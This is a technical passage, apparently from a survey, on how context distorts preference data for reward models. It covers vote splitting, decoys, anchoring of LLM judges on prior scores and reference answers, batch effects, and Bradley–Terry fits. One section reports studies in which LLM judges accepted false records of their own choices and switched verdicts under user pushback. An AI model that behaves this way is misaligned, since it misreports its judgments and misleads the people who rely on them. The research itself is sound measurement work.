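With two responses per set, type 1 makes up exactly half of every mixed set, so the majority's favourite always gets the higher reward. Ordinary pairwise reward learning therefore largely avoids the problem, as Xu and colleagues stress. With four responses, and a language model that produces type 1 80% of the time, type 1's average share of mixed sets is 66%, so a 60% majority is too small to give it the higher reward. The share rises as the language model produces more type 1 responses, so progress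 in training makes the reversal more likely. The share can never exceed two thirds for sets of three or three quarters for sets of four, so the reversal cannot happen when the majority is larger than that.

Some training methods have a related problem even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, uses the log-probability that the language model gives to a message as that message's reward. If 60% of annotators choose y1 over y3, training pushes the model towards making y1 one and a half times as probable as y3. Suppose there are ten type-1 messages and 100 type-2 messages, with equal probabilities within each type. If we ignore the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, type 1 as a whole gets a probability of 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would favour long messages, since there are more ways to word a long message than a short one.

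### Splitting rankings into pairs

Developers can avoid the Plackett–Luce formula by breaking each ranking into all its pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them. Long Ouyang and colleagues did this for OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Their annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking are closely related, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were separate judgments. They therefore put all the pairs from a prompt in one training step.

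Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices into pairs might make reward learning more robust, though they warn of other possible flaws. In their example, the result depends on whether annotators rank all the responses or pick only a favourite. The table shows the rewards each method would recover from y1, y2 and y3, assuming that people order responses of the same type at random. The correct value, from direct comparisons of type 1 with type 2, is +0.41.

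| Annotators report | Fitting method | Reward of type 1 minus type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | Plackett–Luce | −0.29 |
| Favourite only, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | −0.29 |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | +0.69 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | +0.41 |

Splitting a choice into pairs means recording that the favourite beat each of the other responses. Since 30% of people chose y1 and 40% chose y3, y1 is recorded as beating y3 in 30% of cases and losing to it in 40%. The remaining 30% chose y2, and we can't tell from that choice how they would order y1 and y3, so the split repeats the original error.

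A full ranking supplies the missing information. Everyone who prefers type 1 puts both y1 and y2 above y3, so each beats y3 in 60% of rankings. The Plackett–Luce fit to full rankings also gets the order right, but it exaggerates the gap. This is because everyone who ranks y1 first also ranks y2 above y3, which counts in the fit as strong evidence for type 1 in general.

Splitting full rankings into pairs removes the similarity effect when it comes from a mixture of people with fixed tastes. Each person orders y1 and y3 the same way whether or not y2 is present, so the share for each pair is the same as in a direct comparison.

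If an attraction or compromise effect changes how a person orders the responses, it remains when the ranking is split into pairs. Suppose a decoy raises the odds that people rank X above Y from 1 to 1.4. In the pair taken from the ranking, X then beats Y with log-odds of 0.34, although people who saw only X and Y would have been evenly divided. If the developer stores only the pairs, the data don't show that the decoy was there.

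A preference for responses near the top of the list also remains, and it affects every pair from the ranking. The developer can estimate it only by recording the list's order.

### The reversal in a trained reward model

Xu and colleagues tested this problem using a reward model built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. All the data came from the prompt about Oppenheimer and the Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a concise answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. The researchers sampled 100 answers from each model for training and validation, and another 100 from each for testing.

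GPT-4 was also the annotator. The researchers told it to look for an informative answer in 70% of choices and a concise one in the other 30%. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether a set contained one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

The reward model was trained on either 800 pairs or 800 sets of four, then tested on 1,000 pairs. Trained on pairs, it picked the annotator's favourite about 70% of the time. This is close to the best possible result, because a reward model that always favoured GPT-4's answers would still miss the 30% of choices made for conciseness. Trained on sets of four, it was right less than half the time and tended to give GPT-3.5's answers the higher reward.

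Vote splitting predicts this reversal, but only by a small margin. If the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices equally, each gets 23%, compared with 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The fitted reward gap in favour of GPT-3.5 is 0.25. If more than 75% of choices had gone to GPT-4, the reward model should have learned the right order.

The experiment therefore shows that the failure can occur in a real neural network, but it provides little evidence about how often it occurs. Xu and colleagues present results for only one prompt, though they report that others gave similar results. They also chose conditions that favour a reversal. Every set of four answers included three that were nearly interchangeable, and each annotator wanted one of two clearly different things. Responses in real sets will usually differ in quality as well as type, which makes them poorer substitutes for one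 another.

### How strongly do near-copies compete?

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured vote splitting between full answers. Eight language models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and four LLM judges chose the best of two or three answers. In the main test, a judge saw answers from two unrelated models and a third model. The third was either a close relative of the first, such as Llama 3.3 70B beside Llama 3.1 70B, or another unrelated model of similar strength.

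If the near-copy takes votes mainly from the answer it resembles, the unrelated answer's odds against that answer should rise. The log-odds rose by 0.10 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16. This is about a seventh of the shift expected among three equally popular answers if two were perfect substitutes, which is ln 2, or 0.69. A shift of 0.10 could reverse the order of two types of response only if the majority for the better one were below about 52.5%.

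Even this figure may be too high for a reward model. Bakshi and colleagues pooled choices over prompts, and related models tend to do well on the same prompts. That alone can make the pooled odds depend on the third answer, even if the judge's choices follow Luce's rule on every prompt. A reward model compares responses to the same prompt, so the shift within prompts is more relevant. It averaged +0.03 (interval −0.03 to +0.09), although two of the four judges had clear shifts of +0.12.

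However, each of these judges is a single model. Xu and colleagues' reversal depends on disagreement between annotators, which is more likely in a group of people. Bakshi and colleagues also analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. They found a clear shift for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. That shift was much larger, at +0.40, but its interval was wide, from 0.08 to 0.69.

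Similarity has another effect that splitting rankings into pairs would not remove. In 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, relative to unrelated models. For two model sizes from the same generation, the factor was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. One explanation is that people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, which makes the better answer easier to identify.

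Training sets often contain several samples from one language model, so the same effect could distort reward gaps. The evidence is still weak. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but the effect did not hold up in the training part of the data alone.

### Letting one response change another's reward

Instead of removing context from the data, developers can add it to the model. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, give each ordered pair of options a number u_xz, which measures how the presence of z affects x. The probability of choosing x from a set C is

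P(x from C) = exp(the sum of u_xz over the other options z) / the sum of the same expression for every option in C.

For a set of three, the log-odds of x over y are

(u_xy − u_yx) + (u_xz − u_yz).

The first bracket is the log-odds of x over y when they are the only options, and the second is the effect of adding z. IIA holds if the second bracket is always zero. It is 0.34 for a decoy that raises the odds of X over Y from 1 to 1.4, and −0.69 for a near-copy of X that halves the odds. The model adds the effects of extra options together, so two of these decoys would shift the log-odds by 0.67, and so it cannot represent an effect that appears only when two particular options are both present.

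This flexibility requires many more parameters. The table compares Luce's model with the context-dependent model, a compressed version of the context-dependent model that describes each option by two short vectors, and a model that allows any choice probabilities.

| Model | 10 options | 20 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Context-dependent | 89 | 379 | 9,899 |
| Compressed, vectors of length 2 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
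| Any choice probabilities | 4,097 | 9.4 million | 6 × 10³¹ |

The data must also include sets of more than one size. Seshadri and colleagues prove that no number of choices from sets of a single size can determine the model's parameters. For example, if people choose a, b and c from a set of three with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the model can fit these shares while predicting any choice probabilities for the three pairs. Choices from all sets of two different sizes are enough, provided at least one size is neither two nor the full number of options. A developer who always asks for the best of four would not meet this condition.

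*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) uses a narrower model, which assumes that annotators' tastes for different responses are correlated, so someone who likes one response will tend to like its near-copy. It proves that best-of-three choices are enough to identify these correlations, but pairs are not. Like any mixture of fixed tastes, this model can explain similarity effects but not a decoy that raises the target's share.

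Almost every response a reward model scores is new, so separate parameters for each option are of little use, and the model has to compute context effects from the text. Pfannschmidt and colleagues, whose pairwise formula for context effects appeared earlier, also propose a method that averages the features of all the options and then scores each option against that average. In their example, a, b, c and d have feature values of 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the average is 2 for the set a, b, c and 3 for the set a, b, d. Option a scores 1.0 and b scores 0.5 in the first set, and their scores swap in the second. The method can represent more than a sum of separate effects, but it makes it hard to tell which option caused a change.

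Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, try to keep these effects separate. They write the reward of option j in a set as

u_j = v_j + the sum of v_j(k) over each other option k + the sum of v_j(k, l) over each other pair k and l + …

The term v_j(k) is positive when k is a decoy that is worse than j, and negative when k is a rival similar to j. If j lies between two extreme options k and l, v_j(k, l) can be positive, which produces a compromise effect. Choice probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so we cannot tell from the data whether a decoy made X more attractive or Y less attractive.

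DeepHalo computes these terms with a neural network. Each layer averages information from all the options and uses the average to adjust each option's representation. The first layer captures the effects of single options, the second adds the effects of pairs, and so on. With one layer and no features, DeepHalo reduces to the model of Seshadri and colleagues. The number of parameters depends on the size of the network, so a new response adds none. The network ignores the order of the options by design, so a developer would need a separate term to model the effects of display order.

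On 275,609 hotel bookings from Expedia, DeepHalo had a test loss of 2.526, compared with 2.624 for a standard Luce model. A neural network without context effects reached 2.576, so about half of the improvement came from a more flexible function of the hotels' features. In data on shopping trips, a version of DeepHalo limited to effects of one or two other options fitted almost as well as one that allowed effects of any order (1.534 against 1.533). These datasets record real choices rather than experiments, and travellers with different options may also have different tastes, so a better fit does not prove that the options themselves changed anyone's preferences.

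### Trials on language-model preferences

No published reward model appears to apply either Seshadri and colleagues' model or DeepHalo to sets of language-model responses. Methods that train on larger sets often keep Luce's rule. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) trains language models on best-of-several choices and partial rankings, and reports better results than with pairwise methods. One version of its method uses the multinomial logit (another name for Luce's model), and the other uses a model based on ranks. The better results show that the extra data are useful, but not that either choice model correctly describes how annotators choose.

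Bakshi and colleagues tried several alternatives to Bradley–Terry on the Arena votes. One gave each language model a few extra parameters, much like the compressed context-dependent model restricted to pairs. Flexible alternatives like this one improved the prediction of held-out votes by at most 0.02% overall and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models absent from the training data. A correction with only six extra parameters, based on whether two language models were related, did better, but it still improved prediction by only about 0.1%, and nearly all of that improvement came from predicting ties.

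They also fitted the judges' choices with a nested logit, a model that groups similar options and lets them compete more strongly with each other than with options outside the group. The choices from sets of three usually showed this extra competition. But when its strength was estimated from pairs, the model predicted choices from sets of three worse than Luce's rule did for three of the four judges. A context term that works for pairs may therefore fail for larger sets, so developers need to test it on sets of the size they plan to use.

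*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a check for an LLM judge that ranks several responses. The developer shows the judge responses A, B and C, replaces C with D while keeping A and B in the same positions, and counts how often the order of A and B reverses. Some reversals will be random, so the developer should also show the first set twice and subtract the reversals that occur without a replacement.

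## Do reference answers, suggested scores and earlier context anchor a judge?

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) reports the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to shift toward something seen beforehand. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question.

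Language models also follow numerical hints. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three GPT models to predict quantities such as temperatures and share prices, and gave them either a low or a high hint. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answer was higher with the high hint than with the low one. However, some hints, such as last week's lowest share price or another person's forecast, were information that a sensible forecaster would use. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used a test closer to the wheel experiment. They asked models whether they would allocate more than an arbitrary percentage of a budget, such as 87%, and then asked what percentage they would allocate. At least some of their 20 models showed anchoring.

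A judge that labels preference data may see other kinds of anchor, such as a score from an earlier round, a reference answer, or its own verdicts on other responses.

### A score from an earlier round

Some systems have an LLM judge score a draft, send it back for revision and score it again, with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score affects the new one. GPT-5.2 wrote one competent but unexceptional answer to each of 20 tasks, divided equally between summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges then scored these fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three prompt conditions:

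- no information about earlier rounds;
- a note that the text was a revision;
- a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior scores at random, so the scores were unrelated to the quality of the text, but the prompt presented them as genuine. They ranged from 0 to just under 4 because only failed drafts return for revision in such a system. Each judge scored each text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations. The table compares the prior-score condition with the condition that had no information about earlier rounds.

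| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
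| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

The interval excludes zero for seven of the eight judges. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied greatly between texts. Model size predicted the shift poorly, since the smallest Llama model's scores shifted most and the middle one's least. Averaged over judges, scores fell by 0.05 for code review and by about 0.3 for each of the other three task types.

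Scores near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise, which could produce a drop without any anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3 and 4.5 when the judge saw no prior score. The score still fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the prior score, because the prompt that included it also included an attempt number. It also used only failing scores, so we don't know whether a high prior score would raise a judge's score by a similar amount. The judges had no way of knowing that the scores were random, and an examiner who learns that a colleague failed an essay may have good reason to look harder for faults. So the judges may have been reasonable, even though the results show that their judgments were not independent.

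### From shifted scores to reward gaps

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the effect of an anchor depends on how it changes the gap between the two responses' scores. Suppose a judge would score responses i and j at 4.4 and 3.8 without an anchor, and that one point on its scale equals one unit of log-odds.

| Effect of the anchor | Score of i | Score of j | Reward gap | Share choosing i |
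|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Both lose 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Both move a quarter of the way to 2 | 3.8 | 3.35 | 0.45 | 61% |
| Only i loses 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Only i loses 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | −0.1 | 48% |

Shifting both responses' scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, though it could push both below a pass mark. Pulling both scores towards a common anchor by the same proportion shrinks the gap but doesn't change which response leads. A shift that affects only one response can reverse their order. The last two rows use roughly the average shifts of GPT-4.1 and Claude, so Claude's average shift would be enough to reverse a lead of 0.6.

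We can also give each response its own anchor. Write q_i for the score of i without an anchor, a_i for its anchor, and k for the fraction of the distance that the anchor closes. The score becomes q_i + k(a_i − q_i), and the reward gap is

gap = (1 − k)(q_i − q_j) + k(a_i − a_j).

If k is 0.25 and the anchors are 1.5 for i and 3.5 for j, the original gap of 0.6 becomes 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the better response loses slightly more often than it wins.

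These calculations apply results from single answers to pairs of answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test a judge that compares two answers, and such a judge may react differently when one of them is shown with a prior score.

If i has the same prior score in every comparison, the penalty becomes part of its fitted reward, just as a judge's taste for bulleted lists would. The judge's choices violate the Bradley–Terry model when the prior score appears in some of i's comparisons but not in others.

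### Does the value of the prior score matter?

If a prior score pulls a judge's score toward it in proportion to the gap between them, a prior score of 3.9 should barely move a judge that would otherwise give 4.3, while a prior score of 1 should move it much further. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and one piece of creative writing, using prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9. The average score was 5.00 with no information about earlier rounds, 4.80 with a note about revision, and 4.36 with a prior score.

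Kapetanovic and colleagues also read the model's probabilities for the first digit of the score. Without a prior score, the probability of a 5 was 93%. With one, the probability of a 4 was almost 100%, whatever the prior score was. They call this a threshold-like response because the presence of a failing score seemed to matter much more than its value, which fits poorly with a proportional effect.

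However, the first digit is a coarse measure. An average of 4.36 means the judge used decimals, so its score could have changed from 4.1 to 4.7 without changing the first digit. The probe therefore does not rule out a proportional pull, because one strong enough to produce the observed average drop would give scores between about 4.0 and 4.7, nearly all of which start with 4. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and the prior score had almost no effect on two larger Llama models.

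A test by Kapetanovic and colleagues with GPT-4.1 and one summary gives clearer evidence, because it measured how the full score changed with the prior score. They compared the standard prompt with two proposed remedies. One required the judge to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring, and the other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and other information about revisions.

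| Prompt | Score without prior | Score with prior | Total shift | Rise in score per point of prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the standard prompt, the results are close to a proportional pull. The four prior scores averaged 2.48, so closing 27% of the distance from 4.25 would lower the score by 0.47, compared with the observed 0.43. With the warning, the same judge scoring the same text gave a lower score whenever there was a prior score, regardless of its value.

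Neither remedy reduced the total shift, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by almost half. This agrees with Lou and Sun's finding that reasoning and instructions to ignore a hint were not enough to remove anchoring in numerical predictions. The warning may still be more useful for reward gaps than its total shift suggests, because the penalties cancel if both responses have a prior score and lose the same amount, although the full penalty remains if only one has a prior score. We tested only one judge on one text, so we can't assume that the warning works the same way elsewhere.

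### Earlier labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns comply with its rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 re-evaluated the 222 errors. It corrected 21.6% of them when shown no earlier label, 23.0% when told only that it was re-evaluating a message, and 11.3% when shown the old, incorrect label.

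The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen incorrect label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had labelled 167 of them correctly without an anchor, and it switched to the incorrect label it was shown on 17 of those.

The warning worked better here than it had on scores. With it, accuracy on the second group was 74.4% both with and without an incorrect label, although the uncertainty of about five points either way allows for a modest effect. Among the classifier's errors, corrections still fell from 29.7% to 22.5% despite the warning. With step-by-step reasoning instead, the falls were larger in both groups.

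This experiment gave GPT-4.1 only incorrect labels. In practice, about half of the classifier's labels were right, and showing those might have helped GPT-4.1 with messages it would otherwise get wrong. The experiment therefore measures the harm an incorrect label can do, but not the net effect of showing a judge all the earlier labels.

### When the anchor is a reference answer

A reference answer can carry real information. A judge that doesn't know a country's capital should change its verdict when it sees the correct name. To identify anchoring, we therefore need to know whether the verdict became more accurate, not only whether it changed.

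Reference answers change many of a judge's scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), five judges scored responses from 1 to 5, with and without a reference answer marked as worth 5. On two benchmarks, adding the reference changed 35% to 49% of the scores. GPT-4o changed 46% of its scores on both benchmarks, compared with about 16% when the scale was written in Roman numerals. Earlier work had found that references make judges more accurate, so many of these changes may be improvements. Li and colleagues also report a more worrying effect from their own work with a financial assistant, where adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt shifted its scores for other, unrelated answers.

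Wrong references do not necessarily pull a judge's verdict towards them. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade answers by whether they agreed with the reference. In one example, they changed the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to either Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football. A judge that followed the instructions would accept the new name and reject Buffon.

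The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five judges lost on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, whose questions are mostly about people.

| Judge | SciQ, unrelated reference | SciQ, plausible reference | PopQA, unrelated reference | PopQA, plausible reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
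| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The judges often relied on their prior knowledge instead of the reference, which is the opposite of anchoring. On SciQ, Llama's accuracy with unrelated references was 36%. Half of the answers agreed with the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Llama must therefore have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference and rejected some that matched it. When the new reference agreed with a judge's own wrong answer to the question, the judge was about as accurate as with the original reference.

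More explicit instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with unrelated references from 49 to 34 points. Step-by-step reasoning increased this loss to 66 points, but reduced the loss with plausible references from 22 to 18. GPT-5 followed wrong references almost as well as correct ones, as its instructions required, which would also make it more vulnerable to a mistake in a real reference.

Incomplete references are a more ordinary problem, because a question can have several correct answers and a dataset may list only one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines 26 answers that had been labelled wrong based on the references but that human annotators judged factually correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, grading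 by reference was too strict on 66 and too lenient on 5, mostly because the references were incomplete.

These judges followed their references more closely than most of those tested by Lee and colleagues, possibly because the references were accurate but incomplete, so the judges had no obvious reason to reject them. Incomplete references are the most relevant to reward gaps because they help one response and not another. If two answers are equally correct but one gains 0.5 in log-odds by matching the reference, that answer will win 62% of the time. If every comparison for that prompt uses the same reference, the fitted reward will measure agreement with the reference as well as correctness.

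### Other responses in the same prompt

To save money, developers often ask a model to judge many separate items in one prompt. The model then judges each later item after reading the earlier ones and its own verdicts on them.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how much a model's judgement of an item changes when other items are in the same batch. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether comments were harmful, graded short student answers and rated reviews, with 2,000 items for each task. Each item appeared alone and in several random batches of 25. In one case, Qwen3-4B graded a student's answer as correct when it was alone, only partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third.

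Putting the items in new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harm and grading, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes such as rewording the instructions. Four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. The judges' overall ability to separate positive from negative items hardly changed, because items moved in both directions. On star ratings, where the models were much more accurate, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

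Small shifts in an underlying score can change many decisions. Xie and Alanwar assume that the judge passes an item when a normally distributed score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is at the median and context accounts for a share D of the variation in scores, two random contexts give different decisions with probability

arccos(1 − D) / π.

This is 4.5% when D is 1% and 14.4% when D is 10%. The items closest to the threshold change most easily, just as display order changes the choice most easily when the reward gap is small.

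To find the cause, Xie and Alanwar then replaced the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch, which changed 7% to 23% of its later decisions. Replacing the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%.

Earlier verdicts sometimes seem to push a judge's next verdict in the opposite direction, which is a contrast effect rather than anchoring. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. But up to 3.4 points of the 6.4-point difference could arise without any effect of the previous verdict. A rejected proposal is likely to be one of the weaker ones, and no proposal appears twice in a batch, so the other 29 are slightly better on average. The study's uncertainty range for the difference,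 3.9 to 8.9 points, starts just above this limit.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) left earlier questions and verdicts in the conversation and varied whether those verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Twelve models judged code, online comments and meals. Adding a history changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of cases, although some of these changes may have been random. The average shift was about the same after 5 earlier turns as after 50, and an even split had almost as much effect as a history of mostly "no". Having a history at all may therefore matter more than its length or its balance of verdicts.

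The direction of the effect is less clear. Temkit concludes that conversation history pushes models towards "no" by about five percentage points on average. But under the paper's formula, a negative score after mostly "no" answers means the model answered "no" less often than before, while Temkit interprets it as more often. In a follow-up on code review, both kinds of one-sided history raised the probability of "yes" in the two models tested. The published average is therefore not a reliable basis for correcting verdicts.

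If the other items in a batch shift every response's score equally, the shift cancels when we compare responses within that batch, but not across batches. The shift can also be uneven within a batch. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compares relevance scores for passages judged together and one at a time. GPT-4o's scores were similar either way, but Sonnet and Nova Pro gave much lower scores to passages in a batch, except those at the very front. With those two models, a passage at the front would therefore gain an advantage unrelated to its content.

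### Being told that you chose the other response

A false record of an earlier judgment can also influence a judge. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited online, who each chose the better of two AI responses on 20 prompts. For four of these prompts, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected on the next page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not point out the switch in 182 of 200 cases (91%).

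For example, one participant chose a response that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as the one chosen. The participant praised it for providing specific and accurate information. Psychologists call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

The justifications suggest that not everyone adopted the new choice:

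| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the switch | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the response shown instead | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly drew on the substituted response, while a third still described the original one. The page showed only one response, so participants could not compare the two again. The results show that people often fail to notice an error in the record of their choices, but not that 91% changed their preference, since Wu did not ask them to choose again. Participants made their choices before the switch, so those choices would have entered a dataset unchanged, unlike the deliberately corrupted labels on which Wu trained reward models in other experiments.

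Wu's corresponding test on language models did measure whether the answer changed. Fifteen LLM judges compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each judge that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The judges could reread their earlier explanations, so Wu repeated the test with a first answer that contained only the choice. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly for four of the fifteen judges. The most striking reported example was DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still rejected almost every false statement, so they did not need to see their earlier explanations to do so.

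Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but argued that the other response was much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the median judge switched in 91.4% of cases. This figure covers 13 judges because a prompt error affected the other two. The switching reflects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, rather than anchoring on a mistaken record, but it also makes the recorded preference depend on something outside the two responses.

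Suppose a judge chooses i over j 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Someone then contradicts every choice, and a developer records the judge's second answer. If the judge switches a third of the time, i's share falls to 58% and the apparent gap shrinks to 0.32. If it switches 91.4% of the time, i's share falls to 31% and the apparent gap becomes −0.81.

Wu also reports that weak preferences were easier to overturn. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if the judge disagreed with the human label, and a judge can disagree with people confidently. A better test would measure how often the judge changes its choice when asked again without any false statement or pressure, then check whether the least stable choices are also the easiest to overturn.

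## What reward does a Bradley–Terry fit recover from context-dependent choices?

Many of the choices described so far can't be reproduced by any set of rewards, but developers can still fit the Bradley–Terry model to them and get one reward for each response. These rewards have a precise meaning even when the model is wrong, because they make each response's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number.

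### Matching the number of wins

Suppose the data contain n_ij comparisons between responses i and j, and i wins a share p_ij of them. During training, each win over j pushes the reward r_i up by 1 − σ(r_i − r_j), and each loss pushes it down by σ(r_i − r_j). Adding up the pushes from all of i's comparisons gives

total push on r_i = the sum over j of n_ij × [p_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)].

At the best fit the total push is zero, so

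the sum over j of n_ij × σ(r_i − r_j) = the sum over j of n_ij × p_ij.

The right-hand side is the number of comparisons i won, and the left-hand side is the number the fitted model predicts. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove the same condition for pairs of responses sampled from a language model. The condition applies only to each response's total, so the model can overestimate a response's chance of beating one opponent and underestimate its chance against another, as long as the errors cancel.

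For example, suppose annotators choose a over b 60% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 60% of the time. The chain rule requires a to beat c 93% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit these shares. If annotators compare each pair equally often, then for every three comparisons, a wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 on average, b wins 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and c wins 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The rewards that match these totals are 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c.

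| Comparison | Observed share | Fitted share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46.4% | −13.6 |
| b over c | 90% | 76.4% | −13.6 |
| a over c | 60% | 73.6% | +13.6 |

Response b gets the highest reward even though a beats both other responses. The errors for the three pairs are the same size because each response has only two opponents, and its errors against them must cancel.

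When every pair appears equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as their numbers of wins. A response with a higher reward is predicted to win more often against every shared opponent and to beat the lower-reward response more than half the time, so it must have more predicted wins.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when choices depend on a hidden context, Bradley–Terry training combines them by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by their average result against all the others. A hidden context is anything that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The proof covers annotators with different tastes or goals. An unrecorded display order or earlier score is also missing from the input, so training uses only the share of wins averaged over the contexts in the data.

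*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to select a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. In the example, response a is the Condorcet winner. Choosing b is still reasonable for some purposes, because b wins 65% of the time against an opponent picked at random from the other two responses, while a wins 60%. But a developer who wants the response that a majority prefers to each alternative should choose a.

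When a neural network computes the rewards, the fit matches predicted wins to observed wins for features of the text instead of single responses. Suppose the last layer weights a feature that records whether a response has a bulleted list. If training reaches the best weight, the predicted number of wins for bulleted responses over unbulleted ones equals the observed number, whatever caused those wins.

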